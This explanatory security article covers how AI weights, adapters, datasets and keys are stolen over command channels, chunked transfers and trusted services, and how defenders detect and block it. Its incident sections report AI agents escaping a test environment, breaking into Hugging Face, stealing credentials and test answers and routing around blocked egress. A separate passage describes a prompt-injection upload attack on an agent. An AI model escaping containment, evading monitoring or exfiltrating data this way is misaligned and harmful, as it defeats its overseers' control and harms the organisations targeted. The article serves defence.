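# Theft of AI models and data over covert network channels, and how to detect it

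## What thieves take and the routes by which it leaves

AI model theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model, or of the material used to build it, out of the owner's network. A trained model is a set of computer files, and anyone who copies the right ones can run the model on their own machines without paying the owner and without the owner's safeguards around it.

Some thieves already work for the victim. In 2024 US prosecutors charged an engineer who had written software at Google, alleging that the engineer took AI trade secrets and passed them to two firms in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers the case alongside newer accusations. Other thieves break in over the internet, and in July 2026 the intruder at one AI company was an AI system. After reaching the files, any of these thieves must still move the data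 across the edge of the network, where the owner has a last chance to notice the theft and stop it.

### What is worth taking, and how large it is

An AI artifact is any file or record that makes up a model or went into making it. *ATLAS* (2020), MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes models, datasets and the telemetry from a model's use as artifacts. Code, prompts and logs are also artifacts.

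The main target is normally the weights, the numbers adjusted during training to make the model perform well. A large model may have a trillion of them, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each, or one terabyte if they are stored at one byte each, as is common, to save space. Large models therefore range from one to several terabytes. MITRE points out that a thief who has the weights has unlimited use of a service the owner charges for. The thief can also practice ways of fooling the model on a private machine, where the owner can't see, and then try them on the original.

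An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises an existing model, say for a bank's paperwork. The most common kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose one table of weights in the base model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of retraining that table, the developer trains two smaller ones, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to it. The two smaller tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than a hundredth as many. Doing this for four tables in each of 32 layers produces an adapter of about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number. Most adapters are between 10 and 200 megabytes. An adapter does nothing without its base model, but if anyone can download the base model, a thief needs to steal only the adapter to get everything the owner added.

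Datasets range from a few kilobytes of test questions to many terabytes of text and images. Proprietary training data is worth stealing because it is expensive to collect and label, but small or inexpensive datasets can also attract intruders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in at the company, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and had broken out of a testing environment (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). According to the security vendor Elastic, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a server that relays software packages. The only customer content they accessed was a set of solutions, in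 five datasets, to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two collections of hacking exercises similar to the tasks OpenAI had been testing them on. Files of answers are small, so their transfer would not trigger an alarm set for transfers the size of a model.

Credentials, such as passwords and cryptographic keys, are smaller still, and thieves take them for the access they give. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, about the length of a street address, but it is worth as much as the model's weights if it decrypts a copy the thief already holds. System prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) are a few pages of text, training code is often a few megabytes, and logs grow with the number of users.

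Some valuable material is mostly knowledge rather than files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers the techniques and know-how that let a developer get more out of the same computing power. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computation needed to bring a language model to a fixed standard about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stealing these insights could save a rival years. They can also leak through a conversation or from a screen that a visitor can read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways of getting at insights, and the experts they consulted rated the human and organisational ones as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. For model weights, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of an earlier RAND report by the security firm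 Irregular, lists 38. A more important difference is that an owner can gather weights onto a few secured servers but cannot do the same with what researchers know, and network monitoring cannot detect a careless remark at a conference.

### Terms for the way out

*Exfiltration* is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a network or system, such as when malware copies a folder of customer records to a server the intruder rents. *Egress* is all data leaving a network or protected zone, permitted or not, including every reply a chatbot sends to a customer. Exfiltration is hard to detect largely because it has to be picked out of a great deal of legitimate egress.

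An intruder directs malware inside a network through a *command channel*, also called command and control, or C2. For example, malware on an office computer might contact an outside server every few minutes to collect instructions and send back results. Because this connection already works, it is also a convenient way to send out stolen files.

A *covert channel* carries data while looking like permitted traffic or hiding inside it. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* (2017) lists malware named Crutch that used the file-sharing service Dropbox this way. On a network where staff use Dropbox, Crutch's uploads look much like an employee saving documents. Crutch also received commands through Dropbox, so a single connection can be both a command channel and a covert one.

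*Steganography* is the hiding of a message inside ordinary-looking content. Another entry on the same list, LunarMail, could hide stolen data in images attached to emails, and anyone who opened the email would see a picture. With language models, the data might be hidden in the model's own text, so responses need separate checks.

*Data-loss monitoring*, which vendors sell as data loss prevention or DLP, uses tools and rules to look for sensitive data in outgoing traffic. A typical rule holds back an email containing a column of credit card numbers. MITRE recommends such tools against theft over command channels, but only for detecting and blocking sensitive data sent over unencrypted protocols, and several of the malware families it lists encrypt what they send.

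### How MITRE classifies the theft

MITRE catalogues attacks on ordinary computer networks in ATT&CK and attacks on AI systems in the newer ATLAS. Both group attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal) and then by technique (how the attacker tries to achieve it). Defenders use the catalogues' identifiers to label alerts and to check which attacks their tools cover.

MITRE's ATLAS covers this theft under the tactic Exfiltration (AML.TA0010), in which an adversary wants AI artifacts or other information about an AI system, either for their value as intellectual property or to prepare later operations. According to the entry, the adversary usually sends the data over the command channel or an alternate channel, possibly with "size limits on the transmission". One technique under this tactic, AML.T0025, covers exfiltration by "traditional cyber means" and refers the reader to ATT&CK. The referral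 is reasonable because an intruder who is already inside can send out model weights by the same routes as payroll records, and ATT&CK, the older catalogue, has far more cases.

Two ATT&CK techniques match the methods in the ATLAS definition. In T1041, exfiltration over the command channel, the intruder encodes stolen data into the existing connection, using the same protocol as the commands. MITRE lists more than 150 examples, including criminal groups, state-backed groups and malware families. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017) defines the second technique, T1030, as sending data in fixed-size pieces or keeping packets below a threshold, possibly to avoid triggering alerts on transfer volume. The Russian group APT28 split archives into pieces smaller than 1 megabyte, and intruders in another campaign used 3-megabyte pieces. The Helminth malware sent 23 bytes at a time in lookups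 to the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses.

The two techniques often go together. RDAT, OopsIE and several other malware families appear under both, so a defender who finds an unexplained command channel should expect that files may be leaving through it in pieces. The examples are weaker evidence about AI theft, because they mostly concern documents, passwords, screenshots and details of the victim's machines, and none of the descriptions mentions model weights. They show that these routes are in common use, but not how well the routes would work for moving two terabytes.

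MITRE also lists routes that avoid the monitored network, including Bluetooth, mobile data connections and removable drives. Removable drives can carry data out of a network that has no outside connection. A third MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects that both involve. Its page for *AI Artifact Collection*, the step in which an intruder gathers the files before sending them, has a definition but lists no such objects, so it leads to no countermeasures.

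### Distillation, which takes no files

A rival can replicate much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, defines distillation as training one model on another's outputs to replicate its knowledge and capabilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get cheaper versions of expensive ones. Adversarial distillation uses another company's model as the teacher without permission. ATLAS lists it as technique AML.T0024.002, under the same Exfiltration tactic as file theft, which is one reason people confuse the two.

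In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies gained access through the product itself, using the developers' own programming interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that obscure who the customer is. The companies also used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

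The agencies date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they say it drew on include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This inconsistency is a reason for caution about exactly who took what and when. It casts less doubt on their account of the method, which is what matters for defence.

Most tools for catching file theft can't detect distillation, because a distiller needs no malware or command channel in the network, and the data that leaves is what the company sells. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend measures that focus on customers. They advise developers to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and enterprise-scale throughput. They also advise developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers and to share information with cloud providers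 and each other.

Stealing the weights file gives the thief an exact copy of the model, while distillation produces an imitation whose quality depends on the answers its maker managed to collect. Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results as detection improves. This is a forecast from an official who wants to discourage distillation.

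### What size does for the defender

The size of a weights file is the defender's great advantage. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. Enforced upload limits rest on this reasoning. Weights are also generally harder to compress than text, so a thief has less room to shrink them. The table applies the same reasoning to several kinds of material. As a second measure, it uses 1-megabyte pieces, the size APT28 stayed under. It assumes four bytes per token, which is roughly right for English.

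| What leaves | Size | Pieces of 1 MB | Share of a 10 GB allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 TB | 2,000,000 | 200 times the allowance |
| Answers for distillation, one billion tokens | about 4 GB | about 4,000 | 40% |
| An adapter | 100 MB | 100 | 1% |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 1 | effectively none |

The gap is wider still on a very narrow channel. Helminth carries 23 bytes per lookup, so a key needs two lookups, the adapter needs more than four million, and the weights would need about 87 billion.

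*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an intruder in full control of an inference server, a machine that holds a model's weights and produces its responses. It describes a second advantage for the defender. The server's work is predictable, so any activity other than multiplying matrices and sending out text is suspicious. The attacker's main advantage is the volume of legitimate traffic, because customers expect to make an enormous number of calls to the model every day and a popular service may send out a great deal of text.

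A defender who only needs to protect the weights of a large model can get much of that protection by measuring how many bytes leave the network. This method is much less effective for an adapter and useless for a key, because both are small enough to fit within an ordinary day's traffic. To protect those, the defender has to block the route in advance or recognise the content as it leaves.

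## How data leaves over a command channel and what traces it leaves

An intruder stealing files has to collect them, package them for transfer (called staging), send them out of the network and receive them somewhere outside. Each step leaves its own evidence, usually in a different log.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a good case to follow through these stages because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose models broke in, have published accounts of it. OpenAI's technical report lists the stolen data more fully. The models, working as agents, were trying to get the answers to a hacking test.

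### Collection and staging

Collecting data means reading files, and those reads can appear in the server's file-access log, the storage service's access log or the code-hosting service's audit log. Many systems record reads only if the owner turns that on, and an owner who hasn't will miss this stage. An inference server normally loads its weights into memory when it starts and rarely needs to open the file again, so a second program reading the whole file should be investigated immediately. Training data and code are harder to watch because many people and programs read them every day. The signs of theft are an account reading far more than it usually does or opening folders it has never opened before.

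At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for display on the site. They took credentials from those machines and used them to reach private files elsewhere. A read with a stolen credential appears in the log under a legitimate name, so the defender has to check whether that user or machine has any reason to read that file. Identity weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and accounts with excessive permissions, played a material role in nearly 90% of the investigations behind Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026).

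Staging stolen data before sending it out creates new files. Typical signs are a large archive in a temporary folder, an archiving program started by an account that never uses one, or a sudden fall in free disk space. Endpoint monitoring (security software on each machine) records new programs and files, and cloud storage logs record new objects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who used its Claude models for attacks, describes a hacktivist who planted a plugin on victims' websites. The plugin collected passwords as visitors typed them, encrypted them and stored them on the server to be collected later. Traffic inspection can't read encrypted data, so monitoring on the machine itself has the best chance of linking the package to the files that went into it.

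Someone stealing model weights may be able to skip staging, the step of gathering and compressing files before sending them out, because a large model is already stored in a few very big files that compress poorly. An alarm that triggers only on new archives could therefore miss the theft of weights, the most valuable target.

### Why intruders reuse the command channel

By the time an intruder wants to send files out, the command channel has already passed the firewall, and opening a new connection would give the defender another chance to detect the intrusion.

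Malware controlled over a command channel has to check for instructions repeatedly, and these requests form a pattern. The agents at Hugging Face installed a script that fetched a file of commands every five seconds, ran any new ones and uploaded the results to the same place. At that pace, one machine makes 17,280 requests a day, at regular intervals day and night. Firewalls and cloud networks can keep flow logs, which list the two ends of each connection, its time and the number of bytes sent in each direction. Proxy logs add the web address, and DNS logs list the names a machine looked up. Any of these logs can reveal regular check-ins, even when their contents are encrypted.

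The ratio of uploads to downloads changes too. The malware moves little data in either direction while it waits for commands, but uploads rise sharply when it starts sending files, while downloads stay small. For example, an office computer that usually downloads 50 megabytes an hour and uploads 2 has a ratio of 0.04. Sending out a 100-megabyte adapter in that hour would raise the ratio to about 2. Backups and video calls can also raise it, so it is more useful to compare the ratio with the machine's own history.

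Infrequent check-ins also limit how much data an intruder can send. If each check-in carried 1 megabyte, a machine checking in every five seconds could send that adapter in under nine minutes, but two terabytes of weights would take 116 days. At one check-in every five minutes, the adapter would take more than eight hours and the weights about 19 years. An intruder who wants the weights must therefore send more at each check-in, check in more often, use many machines at once or open a separate route for the files, all of which leave further traces.

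Some malware is built to send stolen data by a different route from the one it uses for commands. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* describes malware that the software company JFrog found in npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. The malware received commands from a command server but sent stolen files to private Hugging Face datasets under the attackers' accounts. A defender who measured only the traffic to the command server would have badly underestimated the theft.

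### Sending the data in pieces

Size-limited transfer works against alarms that judge one transfer at a time.

Splitting a file leaves the total volume unchanged and creates more log entries. The pieces are often the same size, except for a smaller one at the end. A 731-megabyte file sent in 1-megabyte pieces produces 731 uploads that look alike. Spacing them out makes the pattern harder to detect but keeps the intruder in the network longer. Checking the daily total for each machine and destination will catch some transfers that a per-transfer alarm misses, though distinguishing a slow theft from ordinary variation requires statistical analysis.

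The Hugging Face agents sometimes moved data in small pieces. One encrypted a 16-megabyte archive of the CyberGym exercises and uploaded it in five parts, averaging a little over 3 megabytes each. Another downloaded a 731-megabyte CyberGym file, and OpenAI mentions no splitting in that case. Alarms tuned only to small pieces could have missed that download.

### When the destination looks ordinary

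Security teams often look for rare destinations, meaning servers that no other machine in the company contacts. This works well against an intruder who rents a server for the theft, but badly when the traffic goes to a service that half the staff use.

SesameOp is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder a hidden way back into a network. Microsoft (2025) reported in November that SesameOp received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The intruders used the interface as a storage or relay point, leaving commands there for the malware to fetch and run. The malware encrypted the results and sent them back by the same route, according to *SesameOp*, an entry in PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks involving AI. In a firewall log, this traffic would look like a company computer using OpenAI.

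Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* reports that Microsoft's incident responders found the backdoor in July 2025 while dealing with intruders who had been in the network for several months. The responders uncovered web shells, which are small scripts that run an intruder's commands through a web server, and developer tools that loaded malicious code libraries. The useful evidence was on the machines. An endpoint log can show which program opened a connection to an AI service, and a developer tool with no AI features should not open one.

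Hugging Face had an even harder version of this problem, because the address was its own. The file of commands sat in a public dataset on its platform, and the infected workers sent their results back there. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the victim's later timeline, which describes the same route. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents also used public services for sharing text, and captured web requests through more than a hundred single-use addresses on other public services. When Hugging Face's network blocked direct outbound traffic, the agents went through an open relay on the platform. Filters that score websites by reputation would not have flagged any of these sites, since they all have good reputations.

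The logs held the right traffic, but investigators couldn't read most of it at first. According to noze, a plain search recovered only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Hugging Face's team recovered four times as many after reproducing the agents' encryption key. Content logs can therefore be worth keeping even when nobody can read them yet.

### Receipt, outside the victim's network

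The last stage happens on machines that the victim doesn't control, so someone else usually holds the records. Hosting companies know who opened an account, what data arrived and who downloaded it. The victim has to ask them for these records, preferably before the intruder deletes the account.

In the Hugging Face case, the receiving end of the transfers left unusually good evidence. The security firm HiddenLayer (2026) found two public repositories that the agents had used as dead drops, places where one party leaves material for another to collect, and examined their contents and edit histories. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base. While investigating an alert of their own, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had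 already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident.

An intruder who uses a commercial AI model in an attack also leaves a record with the model's provider. Anthropic could describe its cases in such detail because the attackers had used Claude to write tools, run commands and sort through what they stole. The provider has no such record when the attacker runs an open model on private hardware.

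### What left Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report lists the following losses.

| What left | Amount | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Private source code | Four repositories | Downloads with stolen credentials |
| CyberGym archive | 16 MB | Five encrypted parts in a public Hugging Face dataset |
| Another CyberGym file | 731 MB | Download to a hijacked cloud container, then again through OpenAI's own package server |
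| Rows of private datasets | Ten from one dataset, a small subset of another | Direct reads with stolen credentials, and copies into a public dataset |
| Credentials, machine details and limited database results | No total given | Mainly the command channel |

The list does not include model weights. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, and it later reported in its timeline that the intrusion did not affect customer-facing models. The agents took other AI artifacts, including benchmark files, dataset rows and code, along with credentials that could have given them access to more.

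The two companies' accounts differ slightly on the database. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement, wrote that its models had obtained test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents read an internal database, but flow logs rule out bulk extraction. Both accounts can be true, because flow logs only count bytes. They can show that a whole database didn't leave, but a few rows would be too small to distinguish from ordinary traffic. Both companies also have reputations at stake, although OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its key findings.

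Hugging Face credits the discovery to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and links related ones. In its later timeline, as noze reports it, the company acknowledges that several tools had already raised signals during the attack, but nothing had combined them or increased their priority. Each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation, according to *SEC536*, a page from the security training organisation SANS. OpenAI had a similar failure. On June 27 one of its tools detected agents scanning its internal research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

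### The cases in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and most of the attackers were people directing AI. One set involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic lists command channels as one of six ways they moved material out, so a company that monitored only those channels would have missed the other five: consumer cloud storage, a private storage device reached over a virtual network, Telegram bots, holding areas inside victims' own cloud accounts, and bulk downloads through ordinary APIs.

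These criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic doesn't say how they got it out. The weights of some large models take up no more space than that. Criminals without government backing can evidently get that much data out of a company, so a model's size alone isn't reliable protection against theft.

The AI material stolen in these thefts was mostly API keys, which let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The ShinyHunters affiliates took such keys from several victims and ran attacks on one of them for about three weeks. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 first stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim for extortion. The actor then stole an AI vendor's keys by planting instructions in its automated testing system, and tried similar attacks on roughly thirty AI companies in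 about four days. The actor wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen approaches. Anthropic reports that all of them failed and that its own systems were never compromised.

The closest case to a stolen model is an espionage operation in which a group that Anthropic links to the Russian state took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. The group appeared especially interested in drone control and AI vision software. Anthropic doesn't say whether the kit included trained weights.

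The same group had AI agents monitor whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Detection that relies on recognising known programs is much less useful against an opponent who can do this with little effort. Measuring traffic is more reliable, since a rewritten program still has to send the same number of bytes. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and describes them as untypical, so they are weak evidence of how often such thefts happen.

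### How much time a defender has

Incident-response firms publish yearly figures from the break-ins they investigate. Palo Alto Networks' figures cover more than 750 incidents, and those in Sophos (2026) cover 661 between November 2024 and October 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Sophos (2025) gives timings for the theft itself.

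| Interval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First access to exfiltration, fastest attacks | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
| Start of attack to exfiltration, median | 73 hours | Sophos, 2025 report |
| Exfiltration to detection, median | 2.7 hours | Sophos, 2025 report |
| Intruder's time in the network, median | 3 days | Sophos, 2026 report |
| Intruder's time in the network, median | 14 days | Kutscher |
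| The same, espionage cases | 122 days | Kutscher |

The 72-minute figure is for the fastest attacks, which were four times as fast as a year earlier. A typical intruder takes longer. The gap between three days and fourteen is probably partly due to the firms' different clients. Sophos includes many companies whose networks it already monitors, and it saw the most improvement among them. For weights, the espionage figure is the most worrying, because a government is a likely customer for them. Moving two terabytes in 72 minutes would take a steady 3.7 gigabits per second, which should be hard to miss. Over 14 days it takes about 13 megabits per second, and over 122 days about 1.5, less than many video calls use.

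Sophos found that 79% of exfiltration took place outside business hours. OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face's security team cut off their access on Monday, July 13, two days after they first ran commands there. The agents had reached the internet on July 8, but the alert that led OpenAI to connect them with the break-in came on July 19.

In Mandiant's investigations, intrusions went undetected for a median of nine days when the victim discovered them and 25 days when an outsider did, according to an article on longform.social. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations, up from 43% a year before.

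By then some of the evidence may be gone. Sophos found many firewalls that kept their logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. A company that discovers an intruder on day 14 and has seven days of firewall logs can't tell how much data left in the first week. Even the common 90-day limit is too short for the worst cases. Kutscher reports that intruders using BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days. Surviving logs are often scattered across systems. Palo Alto Networks' investigators frequently found the evidence afterwards in systems whose data the victim's staff had been trying to piece together by hand during the attack.

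### The thin record on stolen weights

None of these incidents includes a confirmed theft of model weights. SesameOp used an AI service as a route, the Hugging Face agents took test answers and code, and the criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model didn't get it. The prosecution of the former Google engineer concerns trade secrets. Some criminals do now target weights. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the security firm Sysdig had found ransomware aimed at trained models on corporate networks. Such models are expensive to replace and may have no backup. But attackers can use ransomware to extort a victim by locking files without copying them, so this is evidence that criminals value models and much weaker evidence that they steal them.

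Such thefts may be rare, or owners may not notice them. Copying a file leaves the original in place and the model running, so a company with no read logs and only a week of firewall records might never find out. One that did would have commercial reasons not to disclose the theft. Defenders therefore have to plan from thefts of customer records, emails and code. Those cases are good evidence of the routes intruders use and how quickly they move, but much poorer evidence of how a company would notice two terabytes of weights leaving a data centre where large transfers are routine.

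## Listing the artifacts and closing unneeded outbound routes

To notice its weights leaving, a company must know where they are and which connections out of those places are legitimate. It therefore starts by listing every copy of every AI artifact and every outbound flow (a recurring kind of transfer) from the places that hold those copies. It can then close the routes nobody needs.

### Every copy, and everyone who can read it

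The copy that serves customers is easy to find, but ordinary work creates many others. Training software saves checkpoints, which are periodic snapshots of the weights, so that a crash doesn't lose weeks of computing. A late checkpoint can be almost as good as the finished model. Fifty checkpoints of a two-terabyte model take up 100 terabytes. Engineers publish finished versions to a model registry, a catalogue from which other programs download them. Backup software copies all of these. Researchers keep adapters and smaller models on laptops, and partners may run the model in their own clouds.

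Each copy needs its own row in the list, with its size, location, purpose, named owner, deletion date, and who and what can read it. Permission settings show which people and programs are allowed to read a file, and access logs show which of them actually do. An account that hasn't read the weights in a year can usually lose its permission without disrupting anyone's work. Accounts used by programs need particular care, because a backup account that can read every disk in the company can also read the weights.

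Governments already ask for lists like this. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers and operators for a full inventory of their assets, including how those assets connect to each other, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to keep a registry of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model, and to raise an alert when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. The European Commission describes the chapter containing these commitments as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, but such a registry would help a small developer just as much.

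Copies held by partners are the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4, requires partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval for access, but a partner can still configure something incorrectly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside company's evaluation environment. Nobody was trying to steal a model, but the same mistake would open a route out for any weights stored in such an environment.

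Retired hardware belongs on the list too. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* advises owners to track and destroy it, so that nobody can recover weights from a discarded disk.

### Every route out

For each place on the first list, the second list records which program opens an outbound connection, where the connection goes, what it carries, how much it carries on a normal day and who needs it. The company can draft the second list from flow logs and DNS logs. A month of logs will catch weekly and monthly jobs but may miss a quarterly one, so the company also has to ask the people who run the systems. If nobody can explain a flow, it may be an undocumented job or an intruder, and the company should investigate before adding it to the list.

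Some outbound routes run through an intermediate machine, like the package server through which OpenAI's models escaped. To find these routes, the company has to follow each listed flow past the first machine and check what that machine can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new network controls designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet.

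Listing the artifacts and closing unneeded routes is tedious and easy to leave half done. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that limiting how much data could leave the environments holding its weights had been a "forcing function" to understand and control how data flowed out of its systems, and that the work had helped with detection and response. The company was describing its own project and gave no figures, but the explanation is plausible, because when a limit blocks a legitimate transfer, someone complains and the security team finds out what the transfer was for.

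### Denying by default

Companies often leave outbound traffic open to avoid breaking applications, according to *Prevent data exfiltration*, a guide from Amazon Web Services. Under *default-deny egress*, the firewall instead blocks every outbound connection except those to a list of approved destinations, called the *allowlist*. Malware behind such a firewall can't contact an intruder's newly rented server to collect commands or deliver files. The firewall also logs each failed attempt, which stands out because the machine had no reason to make it.

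AWS advises customers to block only traffic that is confirmed or very likely to be harmful, since a wrong block disrupts the business. That makes sense for an office network whose staff visit thousands of websites. But servers that hold model weights have few legitimate destinations, so blocking all others should break very little.

DNS lookups need a separate rule. On Amazon's cloud, lookups that go through the standard DNS service bypass the network firewall, so a strict firewall allowlist would miss malware that hides data in DNS lookups, as Helminth did. AWS sells a separate filter for lookups and recommends turning it on in the first phase, before installing the main firewall. Machines that talk to only a few services can also have an allowlist of the names they may look up.

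### Naming the account as well as the service

An allowlist normally checks where a connection is going. That is not enough for a storage service, where a company's account and a thief's account can share an address. For example, a rule allowing all traffic to Hugging Face would not have stopped the malicious npm package from sending files to the attackers' datasets there.

Private endpoints, which connect a company's cloud network to one of the provider's services without crossing the internet, solve part of this problem. A server that needs only storage can then do without internet access. However, the endpoint may still accept requests to store files in someone else's account. AWS therefore recommends an endpoint policy that blocks requests to buckets (containers for stored files) outside the customer's own organisation. An intruder could still try to make one of the company's own buckets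 readable by outsiders, so the company also needs an alert for buckets that become public or shared.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent that works on files on a user's computer, had the same weakness. Its allowlist permitted connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account, and the filter let the upload through because the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that an allowlist entry is better seen as a "capability grant", because it permits every action available at that address. The filter now accepts only requests that carry the credential issued to the current session.

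Even a rule that names the right account won't stop someone who is allowed to use it. *Data exfiltration protection*, a guide from the data-platform company Databricks, warns that network controls alone don't prevent authorised users from misusing their access, for example by downloading query results. It recommends adding permissions on the data itself and logging every read. It also lists the costs of the network controls, including hourly charges for many endpoints and per-gigabyte charges for traffic through private connections and firewalls. Amazon doesn't charge for one type of storage endpoint, which helps a company that moves terabytes of checkpoints.

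### Separate zones for weights

A zone is part of the network with its own firewall rules and permissions. If the weights have their own zone, an intruder who takes over an office laptop still has to get through another barrier to reach them. The zone also makes default-deny practical, because the company can apply strict rules to a few servers without restricting everyone else's web browsing.

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is RAND's current guidance for developers. For the weights of deployed models, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* puts restricting access by role first, followed by encryption and by storage on secure servers instead of local devices. Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or backup, but an inference server has to decrypt them to use them, so an intruder who controls that server may still be able to read them.

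The 19 controls for weights in RAND's full list include separate network segments, isolated storage and a central inventory, but that short list omits them. The short list ranks controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses, so a control that helps against many threats can rank above one that is especially good against theft. A developer who followed only the short list would restrict who can read the weights but might leave every outbound route open. The baseline controls partly make up for this because they include segmenting networks around sensitive infrastructure and, for systems in use, blocking potentially malicious outbound traffic.

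The full list of 19 controls has its own gaps. It doesn't include an outbound allowlist, and its inventory covers models in production, which would leave out most checkpoints. RAND also lists regular backups as a control against model theft. Backups help an owner recover from ransomware, but each one is another copy that a thief could steal.

Cutting a zone off from outside networks entirely would close more routes but make work there harder. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. But by October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. It had given less attention to matching physical security, in favour of other work.

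### Approval by two people

Under two-party control, no one can access the weights without a second person's approval. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get that approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who steals one employee's account therefore can't use it to read the weights. The security team also knows from the approvals which accesses to expect, so any other access by a person is suspicious.

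Two-party control applies only to people. Inference servers load the weights automatically, so an intruder on one of them needs no approval. Two employees could also collude, or one could deceive the other with a plausible reason for access. The security standard that Anthropic was implementing does not cover theft by insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, or by state programmes that specifically target the company. Two-party control makes theft harder for both groups, but Anthropic did not present its measures as sufficient against them.

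Approvers can also stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Releasing a model's weights is a more serious decision than approving a software agent's next step, but an approver who sees thirty requests a day will probably still start to approve them by habit. The best remedy is to make requests rare, for instance by giving engineers a way to test the model without copying the file.

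### A worked example

Suppose a company has a model with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. It runs the model on one inference cluster (a group of servers working together) and keeps its training files in one storage bucket. Its engineers think there are two copies of the weights, one on the cluster's shared disk and one in the bucket. The inventory lists 25, because the bucket also contains eleven checkpoints, and the nightly backup has duplicated all twelve of the bucket's files. Deleting the ten oldest checkpoints and their backups leaves five copies.

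The company then lists three outbound flows and changes each of them.

| Outbound flow | Before | After | What could still leave |
|---|---|---|---|
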